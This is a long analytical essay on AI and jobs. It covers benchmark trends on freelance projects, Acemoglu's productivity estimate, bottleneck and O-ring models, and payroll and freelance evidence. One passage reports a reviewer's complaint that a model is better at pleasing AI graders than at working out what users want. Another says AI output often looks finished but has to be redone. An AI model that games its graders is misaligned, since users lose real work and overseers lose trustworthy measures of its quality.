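Work that looks finished but isn't can take up other people's time. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, cites a survey in which 40% of 1,150 US workers had, in the previous month, received low-quality AI-generated work that they or a colleague had to redo. A partial score counts the finished portion as a gain but leaves out the time spent redoing the work.

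### How much to conclude from the trend

The strongest evidence for optimists about automation is how fast scores have risen. In November 2025 Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety told Tech Brew (2025) that agents couldn't yet automate people's jobs, but that things might look very different in five years. A year later the best score on his test was more than 16 times as high. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, had already called the July result a significant improvement, though he is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the leading model.

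Welingelichte Kringen reports that the Center now describes the score as doubling every three months, and suggests that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The doubling time fits the figures from October 2025 to November 2026. But the score can't keep doubling for long, because two more doublings would take it past 100%. The ten-part example suggests that progress could slow down before then. Raising the success rate on each part from 80% to 92% increases the share of projects an agent completes from 11% to 43%, but reaching 90% would require a 99% success rate on each part. Newer models also don't always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, half of Manus's earlier score.

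An optimist can reply that a slower rise would still be dramatic, since even 80% would leave little of this kind of freelance work that only people can do. Larger budgets and better software also don't fully explain the progress. Elo ratings were already rising steadily when almost no agent could complete a project, which suggests that agents were approaching the standard before many met it. Hong and colleagues expect something similar at Epoch, where people would hand over tasks one by one as AI becomes good enough at each.

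Sceptics can accept all of this and still object that the test is simpler than real client work. Scale AI says that it chose freelance work because it is self-contained and comes with a clear brief and price. In the Remote Labor Index, the freelancer who supplied the brief had already done the work, so the brief contained everything necessary. Real clients forget to mention things, change their minds and dislike what they asked for. Even a very capable model may handle this badly. In the November 2026 review *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is better at pleasing AI graders.

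But tidy tasks can also put the agents at a disadvantage. Freelancers can ask a real client questions or show a draft, but agents can't do either in the test. Freelancers also chose which of their past work to sell, and probably left out their worst, so the human standard may be higher than what clients usually get. There are also signs that some models can handle vague instructions. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick told Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment salespeople about planned park and water projects. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. This is impressive, but it is one demonstration by an enthusiastic user, and writing the first issues doesn't show that the newsletter can attract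 customers.

Freelance projects also depend less on what happened before than most jobs do. According to Futurism, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2025 that agents lacked long-term memory and couldn't learn continually from experience. This hardly matters for a single logo or floor plan, because the client may never hire the same freelancer again. But an employee who forgot every correction by the next morning would be much less useful, even if each day's work was good. If agents still have this weakness, a high score on the Remote Labor Index would overstate how well they could do a permanent job.

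## How economists get from automated tasks to jobs and output

If AI could do a fifth of all the work in an economy, output might rise by a quarter or by less than 1%. Economists can defend either figure, because the result depends on how much firms save by automating a task and on what the people who did that task do instead. The effect on jobs is even harder to predict, because people may keep their jobs after AI takes over most of the tasks.

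### Acemoglu's estimate of less than 1%

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, contains the best-known low estimate. Acemoglu estimates how much AI will add over ten years to total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital. He relies on Hulten's theorem, which implies that when a task gets slightly cheaper, the gain to the whole economy is roughly the task's share of all costs multiplied by the percentage saving. For example, a firm that spends 5% of its budget on bookkeeping saves 1% of its budget if bookkeeping becomes 20% cheaper.

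His calculation has four steps.

1. AI can do or speed up about 20% of the work in the US economy, measured by pay.
2. Within ten years, firms will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that work, which is 4.6% of the total.
3. On these tasks AI reduces labour costs by 27% on average. Labour makes up only a little over half of what the tasks cost, so the overall saving is about 14%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66%.

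This gain is the total for the decade. US productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, so AI would add in ten years what the economy normally gains in four months.

Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes an early draft in which Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by 0.71%. He thought even this might be too high, because the early experiments with AI used tasks that are easy to learn, while many other tasks depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success that a model could learn from. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his estimate as a 0.55% rise in productivity and a 1% to 1.5% rise in GDP. GDP rises more than productivity because firms also invest in extra equipment.

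### Where the inputs come from

The 20% comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI. Human reviewers and GPT-4 read short descriptions of tasks and judged whether a language model, or software built on one, could halve the time each task takes without reducing quality. The study didn't test whether a model could do the tasks. AI agents now attempt work that few people would have given a chatbot in 2023, so a new study would probably produce a higher figure.

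The 23% comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), in which Maja Svanberg and colleagues studied only computer vision, software that interprets images. One of their examples is a bakery whose five bakers each spend 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. At salaries of $48,000, the checking costs about $14,000 a year, far less than a custom vision system would. Svanberg and colleagues found that automation would pay for itself on tasks that account for 23% of the wages paid for visual work. Acemoglu applied their figure to AI in general. This is probably the weakest of his inputs, because many firms can share one language model and pay only for what they use, which makes upfront costs matter much less than they do for the bakery.

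The 27% is the average result of two experiments. In one, ChatGPT cut the time professionals needed for short writing tasks by 40%. In the other, customer-service staff with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour. Both experiments used models that are several generations old and measured how much AI helps a person. If an agent does the task alone, the firm saves the worker's wage for that task, minus the price of the agent and the cost of checking its work.

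The table shows how the result changes with the inputs. Only the first row is Acemoglu's; the others are illustrations.

| Assumption | Work AI can do or speed up | Part worth automating | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| More work within AI's reach | 50% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.7% |
| Automation always pays | 20% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
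| More work within reach, and half of it worth automating | 50% | 50% | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, with a much larger saving | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |

The gain in the bottom row is about 1.2% a year, which would be a major economic event. It requires no extraordinary assumptions, but all three inputs have to rise together.

Forecasts of an economic transformation depend most on the cost saving. Even if firms used AI for every task in the economy, a saving of 14.4% would raise productivity by only about 1.6% a year over the decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted US growth of 10% to 15% a year, according to The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust*. No change to the first two inputs can produce growth like that. Such growth would require AI that does most work at a small fraction of the present cost, or AI that greatly speeds up scientific discovery. Acemoglu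 leaves out revolutionary effects on science because he considers them unlikely within ten years.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins with the four ways Acemoglu's paper allows AI to raise productivity. His estimate of 0.66% covers two of these, AI taking over tasks and AI helping people do them. It leaves out the other two, which are improvements to work that machines already do and the creation of new tasks. Acemoglu expects some of the new tasks to be harmful, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation.

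### The 2026 restatement

In a July 2026 essay, Acemoglu repeated his claim that AI would replace about 5% of what people do within ten years. According to Inc. Russia, he reasons that by the end of the 2020s AI will be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20% of US work, and that firms will automate about a quarter of that in a decade, judging by how electricity and computers spread. Acemoglu calls this a rough estimate.

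The result has barely moved, but the second input now comes from the history of adoption instead of the cost of computer vision. The ten-year period also ends later, since Acemoglu had already written "about 5%" over the next decade in December 2024, in Mint's *The world needs a pro-human AI agenda*. In an interview recorded in the month the essay appeared, Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), he said he would revise his numbers "up a little bit, but not radically". Models had advanced faster than he expected, but the applications firms need to use them had developed slowly. The 5% is therefore mainly a judgement about how fast firms will change, and evidence of better models does little to refute it.

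Acemoglu's estimate also depends on his assumption that AI won't soon do most work, so citing it as evidence for that claim would be circular. He told Lichtenberg that really large productivity gains from automation would require something close to AGI, which he doubts is near. Somebody who expects AGI by 2030 can accept his method but reject his first input.

### Bottlenecks

Hulten's theorem works well for small changes. For large ones, the effect on output also depends on whether people want more of whatever AI makes cheap. The Korea Times article, by an Oxford researcher, argues that even if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20% of the US and British economies, total output would rise by only 20%. That is right if customers want twice as many goods, contracts and loans. If they want the same mix as before, almost half of the workers in these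 sectors have to move elsewhere, and output rises by 11%.

Now suppose AI can do far more. An economy has 100 workers, each doing one of 100 equally long tasks, and everything it makes requires all 100 tasks in fixed proportions. AI takes over 80 of the tasks at no cost. The 80 people who did them join the other 20, so five people now do each remaining task, and the economy can produce five times as much. It can't produce more than that, however good AI is at its 80 tasks. If AI does 95 tasks, 20 people can work on each of the other five, and output can rise twentyfold. In general, if AI does a share *s* of the tasks, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*). At 100% this limit disappears because production no longer needs people, and output depends on machines, energy and materials.

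Economists usually allow for some flexibility in the proportions. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones did so in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), with a production function that one can write for *n* tasks as follows:

Y = ((X₁^ρ + X₂^ρ + … + Xₙ^ρ) / n)^(1/ρ), where ρ < 0

Y is total output, and each X is the amount of one task that people or machines do. Because ρ is negative, Y is a kind of average that depends mostly on the smallest amounts. If ρ is −1 and there are two tasks, one done once and the other 100 times, output is 1.98, whereas the ordinary average of 1 and 100 is 50.5. Doing the second task a million times would raise output only to just under 2. Aghion, Jones and Jones conclude that growth may depend less on what machines do well than on essential tasks that remain hard to improve.

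The more negative ρ is, the closer the economy comes to fixed proportions. The limit depends heavily on how much flexibility there is.

| Share of tasks AI does at no cost | Greatest rise in output, fixed proportions | Greatest rise in output, ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times |
| 100% | No limit from labour | No limit from labour |

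When ρ is −1, the limits are the squares of those for fixed proportions. More people work on the remaining tasks, and each hour of their work is also worth more because everything else is plentiful.

Bottlenecks only partly support the argument, often made, that AI's effects will be modest. Even a fivefold rise in output over 20 years would mean growth of more than 8% a year. The limit that bottlenecks place on output also rises fastest when AI can do nearly everything. It doubles when AI goes from doing 80% of tasks to 90%, and doubles again from 90% to 95%.

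A better reason to expect modest effects is that people can't easily switch to different work. An accountant can't become an electrician in a week. If AI took over 80 tasks in the imaginary economy and nobody switched, 80 people would be out of work and output would be unchanged. Output would rise if those people moved to the remaining 20 tasks, which are the bottleneck. If AI's work were free, nobody could charge for it, so the income from the larger output would go to the people doing those 20 tasks. In reality AI companies do charge, and they would keep some of that income.

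### Why a job can outlast most of its tasks

In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, predicted that AI would fully automate the tasks of lawyers, accountants and project managers within 12 to 18 months. In June he added that he didn't mean their jobs would be automated, according to Centrum.cz. Rediff's *AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade* reports that by October he was sharing Acemoglu's 5% estimate on social media. There are good economic arguments for his distinction between tasks and jobs, though it may look like a retreat.

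One approach starts from Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the type of seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Kremer's model multiplies the quality of every task to get the quality of the final product, so one badly done task can ruin good work on all the others. Acemoglu has experienced this with Dragon dictation software, which Inc. Russia reports he has used since 1997 because of trouble with his hands. A recent version is said to be 99% accurate, but errors in the remaining 1% can change the meaning of a sentence, so he has to reread every email.

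Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply Kremer's model to AI in *O-Ring Automation*. For example, a worker might divide a week equally between four tasks and do each at a quality of 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The product is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.41. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality, and the worker uses the extra time to raise the other three to 0.9, the product is worth 0.58, about 40% more, and the worker is more valuable to the firm. If the machine's quality were only 0.5, the product would be worth 0.36, and the firm would be better off without the machine even if it were free. Gans and Goldfarb infer that estimates that just add up the tasks AI can do will overstate how many people lose their jobs.

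In the same model, automation can also hurt the worker. Suppose machines do three of the tasks at 0.95 and the worker, who now has all week for the fourth, does it at 0.99. Without that worker, the firm has no product. Once a machine can also do the fourth task at 0.95, keeping the worker improves the product by only 4%. The worker's bargaining power can therefore grow for years as AI improves, then mostly disappear when AI can do the last task.

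The economist Luis Garicano gives another reason in *Take the 'messy' job. It will pay off*. He argues that the tasks in most jobs depend on one another and so may not be separable. In his examples, printed in DT Next, AI can identify many diseases on a scan as well as the best doctors, but a family doctor also has to approve the diagnosis, explain it to the patient and carry out the treatment with nurses. She can do this well only if she understands how the diagnosis was reached. A business consultant can let AI calculate revenue and prepare the slides, but has to know why a recommendation is right to defend it to the client. Garicano thinks the safest jobs are those in which a person has to answer for the result. He notes that the number of US computer programmers, who write code, fell by 30% between 2022 and 2025, while the number of software developers, who also work out what users need,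 rose by 10%.

These examples show why a client would still want a doctor or a consultant, but not how many the economy needs. A doctor who spends ten minutes understanding an AI's diagnosis instead of an hour making her own can see more patients. Suppose 100 radiologists read a million scans a year and AI lets each read twice as many. If hospitals then order 1.5 million scans, they need 75 radiologists. They need all 100 only if the number of scans doubles, and more than 100 if it rises further.

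Radiology has gone the way Garicano would predict. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that Geoffrey Hinton told a conference ten years earlier that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 approved AI imaging products and describes the shortage of radiologists as a crisis. Hinton was largely right about the software, but he mistakenly treated reading scans as the whole job. However, the shortage is partly due to an ageing population that needs more scans, so it isn't clear how much of the demand for radiologists comes from the messiness of their work.

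### New tasks

When machines took over farming, people found other work, much of it new. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built this pattern into their models of automation. When a machine takes over a task, income moves from workers to the machine's owners, so labour's share of national income falls. New tasks in which people have an advantage raise that share again. Whether workers do well depends on which process is faster.

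On Conversations with Tyler, Acemoglu said that new tasks account for 40% to 50% of the work people now do in the US, and called the economist David Autor's data on this much better than his own. He thinks new tasks, more than automation, explain why wages grew so fast in the decades after 1945. Workers did worse when automation outpaced new tasks. When robots took over welding and painting in the 1990s and 2000s, wages fell for the workers who had done those jobs and in the places where they lived. The effects also depended on how firms used the robots. Japanese and South Korean carmakers redesigned jobs around them and created new tasks, which American companies did much less.

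Acemoglu's interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, objected that new tasks often come from the same machines that replace old ones, so one can't blame automation for the losses without also crediting it for the gains. He also said that labour's share of US income had fallen by only two percentage points, from 62% to 60%, if one counts pay in company stock. Acemoglu agreed that machines create new tasks, but replied that nothing guarantees the right balance between replacing old tasks and creating new ones.

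He is unsure what the new tasks will be this time. "I don't think we know those yet," he told MIT. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that the market may produce too few new tasks because of poor incentives for firms and developers and an ideology in favour of automation. They prefer AI that extends people's judgement and helps them learn skills faster, and propose changes to taxes and competition policy to encourage it.

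### If machines can do the new tasks too

All of this assumes that people will be better than machines at enough of the new work. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks AGI would make that assumption false.

1. Earlier machines replaced particular human abilities, such as strength or routine calculation.
2. The people they replaced moved to work that needed abilities the machines lacked.
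3. AI that matched people in every ability relevant to work could also do new tasks as soon as anybody invented them.
4. New tasks would then no longer create demand for human labour in particular.
5. Employers would have no reason to pay a person more than the cost of a machine that does the same work, and this cost would keep falling.

If a machine can do an hour of someone's work for $2, that person can't expect to earn much more than $2 an hour, however rich the economy has become.

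In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines take over increasingly complex ones. If task complexity has no upper limit, and enough of the economy's work is very complex, people always have something left to do and wages can rise forever. If people can only handle tasks up to a certain complexity and machines reach that level, wages collapse. Wages may collapse even earlier if automation displaces workers faster than investment creates uses for them.

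Korinek's argument is about machines that can do everything, so cases in which machines could do only some work don't test it. The usual objection is that people have predicted the end of work for centuries. Chicago Booth Review begins its list of such predictions in 1589, when Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine because it would reduce her subjects to beggars, but that machine could only knit. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was wrong about what machines would be able to do, so his error is not evidence about what would happen to wages if machines could do all work.

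The third step is the most open to dispute. Some new work may go to people because customers want a person, or because the law requires someone to take responsibility, as Garicano emphasises. No one knows how much of the economy such work could support. AI would also need capable robots to match people at physical work. Until it had them, tasks such as caring for patients and wiring houses would remain bottlenecks, and office workers who lost their jobs would compete for that work.

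AI has already created one new task, checking what AI agents produce. People still do this better than the Center for AI Safety's AI judge, though developers quickly began automating it.

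## Adoption and employment so far

Acemoglu's low estimate depends mostly on his judgement that firms will be slow to use AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so there are now four years of evidence on how fast firms have adopted AI and what has happened to jobs. US unemployment is low, and most executives in a recent survey reported that AI had little measurable effect on their firms. But employment of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI has been shrinking, and demand for some kinds of freelance work has fallen.

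### Why capability may reach workplaces slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects. They divide AI's spread into four stages.

1. Researchers invent a method, such as a new way of training language models.
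2. Companies build products with it, such as an AI code editor.
3. People and firms adopt the products and learn what they are good for.
4. Firms reorganise their work around the products, and laws and norms adapt.

Each stage depends on the ones before it. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, adds that researchers learn from how people use the products, so slow adoption can hold back invention too. In an interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan said that adoption works differently from technical progress because it depends on how fast people change their behaviour and organisations find new business models.

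The last two stages take longest where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the program partly relied on doctors already suspecting sepsis. A hospital that knows about this failure will test the next program for longer, and its lawyers will ask who is liable if a patient dies.

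Safety and liability are good reasons to expect slow change in medicine, law and transport, but weaker ones in illustration or copywriting, where a mistake such as a bad logo does much less harm.

### How factories adopted electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. At first, owners often just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved them little. The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, but they needed new buildings, and managers and workers had to learn new ways of working.

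*New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* summarises the economic historian Paul David's work on how long US factories took to electrify. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened. Factories were about half electrified after roughly forty years. Productivity growth then sped up by five percentage points in the 1920s, which David linked to the installation of small motors.

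Part of the delay came from having to build power stations and lay wires, rather than from reorganising factories. Only 3% of American homes had electric lighting in 1899, even though replacing a gas lamp with a light bulb doesn't require redesigning the house. AI reaches its users through computers and phones they already own, so this cause of delay mostly doesn't apply. An article published by the IMF (2025) also notes that computing raised productivity faster than steam did in its early decades, and concludes that societies have become better at using new technology. Forty years is therefore probably too long an estimate for AI, though the reasons for reorganising slowly still apply.

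Slow change can also hurt workers. In the early decades of the Industrial Revolution, real wages stagnated while output per worker rose, according to the IMF article.

### Whether AI workers could join a firm like remote staff

People who expect faster change reply that AI, unlike the electric motor, might be able to redesign the workplace itself. A firm can take on a remote employee within weeks by giving her an email account, access to the shared files and a manager, without rebuilding anything. If an AI agent could do everything she does at a computer, the firm could take it on in the same way and then run a thousand copies. Agents could also do much of the reorganising themselves, for instance by replacing old software and rewriting procedures. The time people took to adapt to electrification may therefore be a poor guide to how long firms will take to adapt to AI.

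*AI is not normal technology* makes a related objection. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies, since the effects would start slowly in either case.

The reply is reasonable for agents as capable as a good remote employee, but current agents aren't that capable. Epoch would have sent back all the work that the best models did on its staff's tasks, and an agent that forgets yesterday's corrections can't learn how a particular firm works. Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), in *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*, reports that clients' agents have been posting jobs on Upwork to get people to do what the agents can't. According to Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, the agents haven't had much success so far.

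Better agents would not remove all of the delay. A hospital can hire an outstanding doctor within weeks, but she will need longer to change how the whole hospital treats patients, because she needs evidence, approval and her colleagues' cooperation. Agents could prepare the evidence faster than she could, but they couldn't make a regulator or a sceptical senior nurse trust it.

The rapid growth in AI companies' revenue and user numbers gives the reply some support. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* counts generative AI tools among the fastest-adopted technologies in history and cites a 2024 McKinsey report in which 71% of organisations regularly used generative AI in at least one part of their business. But a subscription brings in the same revenue whether an employee uses it for ten minutes a month or all day. Counting users also exaggerates how much work has changed. Narayanan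 and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. People surely use it more now.

### What surveys of firms measure

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. It originally asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, so a bakery that used ChatGPT just to write job adverts could truthfully say no. By autumn 2025, about one firm in ten said yes. The Bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, and the share soon rose to more than one in six. Most of that increase must come from the new wording, so joining the two series would overstate how quickly adoption grew.

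The Census figure is also a share of firms, so a two-person plumbing business counts as much as a bank. This helps explain why McKinsey reported 71% for 2024, when the Census figure was still below 10%. Neither survey measures how much of a firm's work AI does.

Firms that use AI don't necessarily get much out of it. In a press release from Upwork (2026), the Stanford economist Nick Bloom mentions a survey of nearly 6,000 executives, most of whom reported little measurable impact so far. Executives may overlook small savings or not measure them, but they would probably notice if AI had replaced a tenth of their staff.

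National statistics show a similar pattern. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 12 possible signs that AI is causing explosive growth in the US. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of this, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. Productivity growth remained at its recent level. One of the two strong signs was the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, but this share was rising long before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about AI in particular.

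### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. Their Stanford lab now updates it every month with data from ADP, a company that runs the payroll for one in six US workers. The sample is 25,000 firms that stayed with ADP for the five years to April 2026 and employed 4.6 million people in November 2022. The lab ranks over 730 occupations by exposure to AI, using the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*, and divides them into five groups. It compares how employment in each group has changed since ChatGPT came out.

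| Workers | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 to 25 | −3.8% a year | +2.0% a year |
| All ages | +1.1% a year | +2.0% a year |

Over the three years and five months to April 2026, these rates add up to a gap of about 18% for young workers and 3% for workers of all ages. Employment fell substantially among young software developers and customer-service staff but grew among young home health aides.

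The lab also used Anthropic's data on what people in each occupation use its models for. Young workers did worse in occupations where people mostly delegate whole tasks to AI. Their outcomes had no clear relationship with how often people use AI as a collaborator. One would expect this pattern if AI were doing work that firms used to give to junior staff.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists several studies that support or challenge this explanation. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler also found that junior staff make up a falling share of new hires in exposed jobs, but they attribute it to remote work. Most jobs that AI can help with are done at a computer, so many can also be done from home. New employees learn a lot by sitting next to experienced ones, so a firm whose experienced staff work from home may decide that beginners are too much trouble to train. Brynjolfsson and his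 co-authors found that the gap remained after they controlled for remote work, interest rates and the technology industry. Because exposure to AI and exposure to remote work overlap so much, the result may depend on how researchers measure each.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same difference between young and older workers in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI were the cause, one would expect the largest losses in the firms that use it most. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger did find this pattern in the US, where junior employment fell sharply in firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't. Another US study, by Tucker, found that early-career hiring declined just after ChatGPT's release, but parts of the trend may have started earlier.

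The payroll sample leaves out firms that opened, closed or changed payroll provider during the five years. If new companies are hiring the young programmers that established ones no longer want, the lab's figures would not include those hires.

Researchers who look at the whole labour market mostly find nothing unusual. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure to AI and employment, and studies of graduates haven't found a jump in unemployment. This is compatible with the Stanford result, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but became a teacher reduces the number of young programmers without being unemployed. The payroll data are reasonable evidence that young people are finding it harder to get into exposed occupations, but weaker evidence that AI is the reason, and they don't show that these people are out of work.

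### More code, but not many more releases

Programmers use AI more intensively than most people, so any gains should be clearest in software. In experiments, programmers finished tasks faster with GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant. But studies of developers' output in ordinary work have found that coding activity rose far more than the number of releases (new versions that users can install).

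This is the bottleneck problem on a small scale. Before a team can release anything, somebody has to decide what users need, review the code, test it and fix what breaks. If writing code is 30% of the work behind a release, a team that got all its code instantly could release only about 43% more, unless AI also sped up the rest.

Counting releases can understate the benefit of coding agents, since one release may contain more improvements than before. Counting lines of code or code changes can overstate it, because an agent may produce a lot of code that somebody later has to delete. Neither count measures whether users got better software. The gap between the two counts shows that a firm can't infer how many programmers it needs from how much code its agents write.

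### Freelance work

AI's effects on demand for workers should appear in freelance markets before they appear in ordinary employment statistics. A client who decides to use AI instead of a freelancer doesn't post the next project, whereas an employer would have to dismiss somebody.

*Who Is AI Replacing?* compared online job posts for writing and coding with posts for work that requires manual skills. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to posts for manual work. Posts for creating images fell by 17% after image generators came out. The remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and better paid, but more freelancers competed for each one.

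Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, did a longer study of 49,610 Upwork freelancers, who completed about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. This is much less than 21%, but the two studies measured different things, so the difference doesn't mean that demand has recovered.

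Siddiq and Zhang also tested how well freelancers' education, experience and client ratings predict who gets hired. In the exposed categories, the combined predictive power of these factors fell 7.8% after ChatGPT came out, while the posted hourly rate became more important. If a beginner with AI can produce roughly what an expert produces, clients have reason to give less weight to expertise and more to price. Experts can then lose income even if clients hire as many people as before.

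Upwork's own figures show that AI can affect creative work and professional services differently. Freelancers started 90% more contracts for AI-assisted creative work than a year earlier, but earned 13% less on each. Together, these changes would have raised their total earnings by about 65%, though many more people may have shared the money. In professional services where experts use AI, the volume of work grew by 72% and earnings by 22%. Upwork makes money from freelance contracts, so it has a reason to publicise growth.

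OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published on 10 November 2026, also found that demand was shifting rather than simply disappearing. Clients were asking for new combinations of skills, and projects related to AI had larger budgets and involved more hours. Clients with ambitious projects may be more likely to ask for AI, so this doesn't show that AI made the projects bigger. A study of posted projects also has trouble detecting the ones that clients never posted because ChatGPT did the work. Both companies benefit from the conclusion that AI creates work.

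Some of that missing work may show up in how people use ChatGPT. In an earlier report on business accounts, OpenAI classified messages by the occupation whose tasks they concerned. Of the messages tied to a particular occupation, 43.5% concerned one other than the sender's. A shop manager who asks ChatGPT to write a contract or fix a website might otherwise have hired someone or gone without.

The study with Upwork came out the day Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, so its data can't show how clients will respond to a model that good.

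### Why unemployment and test scores are weak evidence about each other

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025 (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%*, 2026). A year earlier it was 4.5% (The Standard, *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4.0%*, 2026). If AI had already left millions of Americans out of work and looking for jobs, the rate would be much higher.

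IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) reports that the labour force, which consists of people who have a job or are looking for one, had shrunk by about 1.04 million in a year. Combined with the two unemployment rates, this implies that unemployment fell because fewer people were looking for work, while roughly as many had jobs as a year earlier. Economists mostly attribute the smaller labour force to retirements and tighter immigration rules. AI could in principle have made some people give up looking, but one would then expect a rise in the number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job, and that number fell by 547,000 in November.

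Hiring is weak by past standards. Employers added 70,000 jobs a month on average in 2026, compared with 166,000 in 2023 and 2024, and The Standard reports that young Americans have found it almost impossible to get hired. But fewer people are entering the labour force, so the economy may need hardly any new jobs to keep unemployment steady. The AI boom is also creating some jobs in building data centres and the equipment inside them.

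A large change in a small group may barely move a national rate. In the Stanford sample, workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of all jobs, and the most exposed occupations accounted for 38.3%. If young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else, those in the most exposed occupations would hold 2.8% of all jobs. An 18% loss in that group is about 0.5% of all jobs, so unemployment would have risen by about half a percentage point even if none of these people had found other work.

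The November figures also came too early to show much about the newest models. Official employment surveys cover the period around the 12th of the month, two days after Fable 5.2 topped the Remote Labor Index. A firm that wanted to replace staff with it would first have to test it, and might then wait for people to leave rather than dismiss anyone. Bartesian, a Chicago company that makes cocktail machines, told the Associated Press that it is limiting hiring because of AI but has no plans for layoffs. Senior executives now make up 10% of its staff, down from 50% five years ago, and it says that AI lets it hire more junior people instead. This is only one company, but its account suggests that AI doesn't always hurt beginners' job prospects.

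The reverse inference, from what AI can do to how many people firms will employ, is just as unreliable. A score of 41.3% on freelance projects doesn't mean clients need 41.3% fewer freelancers. To use the model instead, clients have to know it exists, write a brief as complete as the ones in the test, and find somebody who can tell the good results from the bad. They may also order more work if it gets cheaper.

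The Mayo Clinic, a leading hospital, has overcome most of these obstacles. According to Prospect, it uses over 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, yet it has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton predicted that AI would outperform them. Someone forecasting employment there from the models' accuracy would probably have expected the number to fall.

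## Forecasts of when AI will do most work

Forecasts of when AI will do most work range from 2027 to the end of the century. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They write for the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In AI Impacts' latest survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2098, according to Portfolio.

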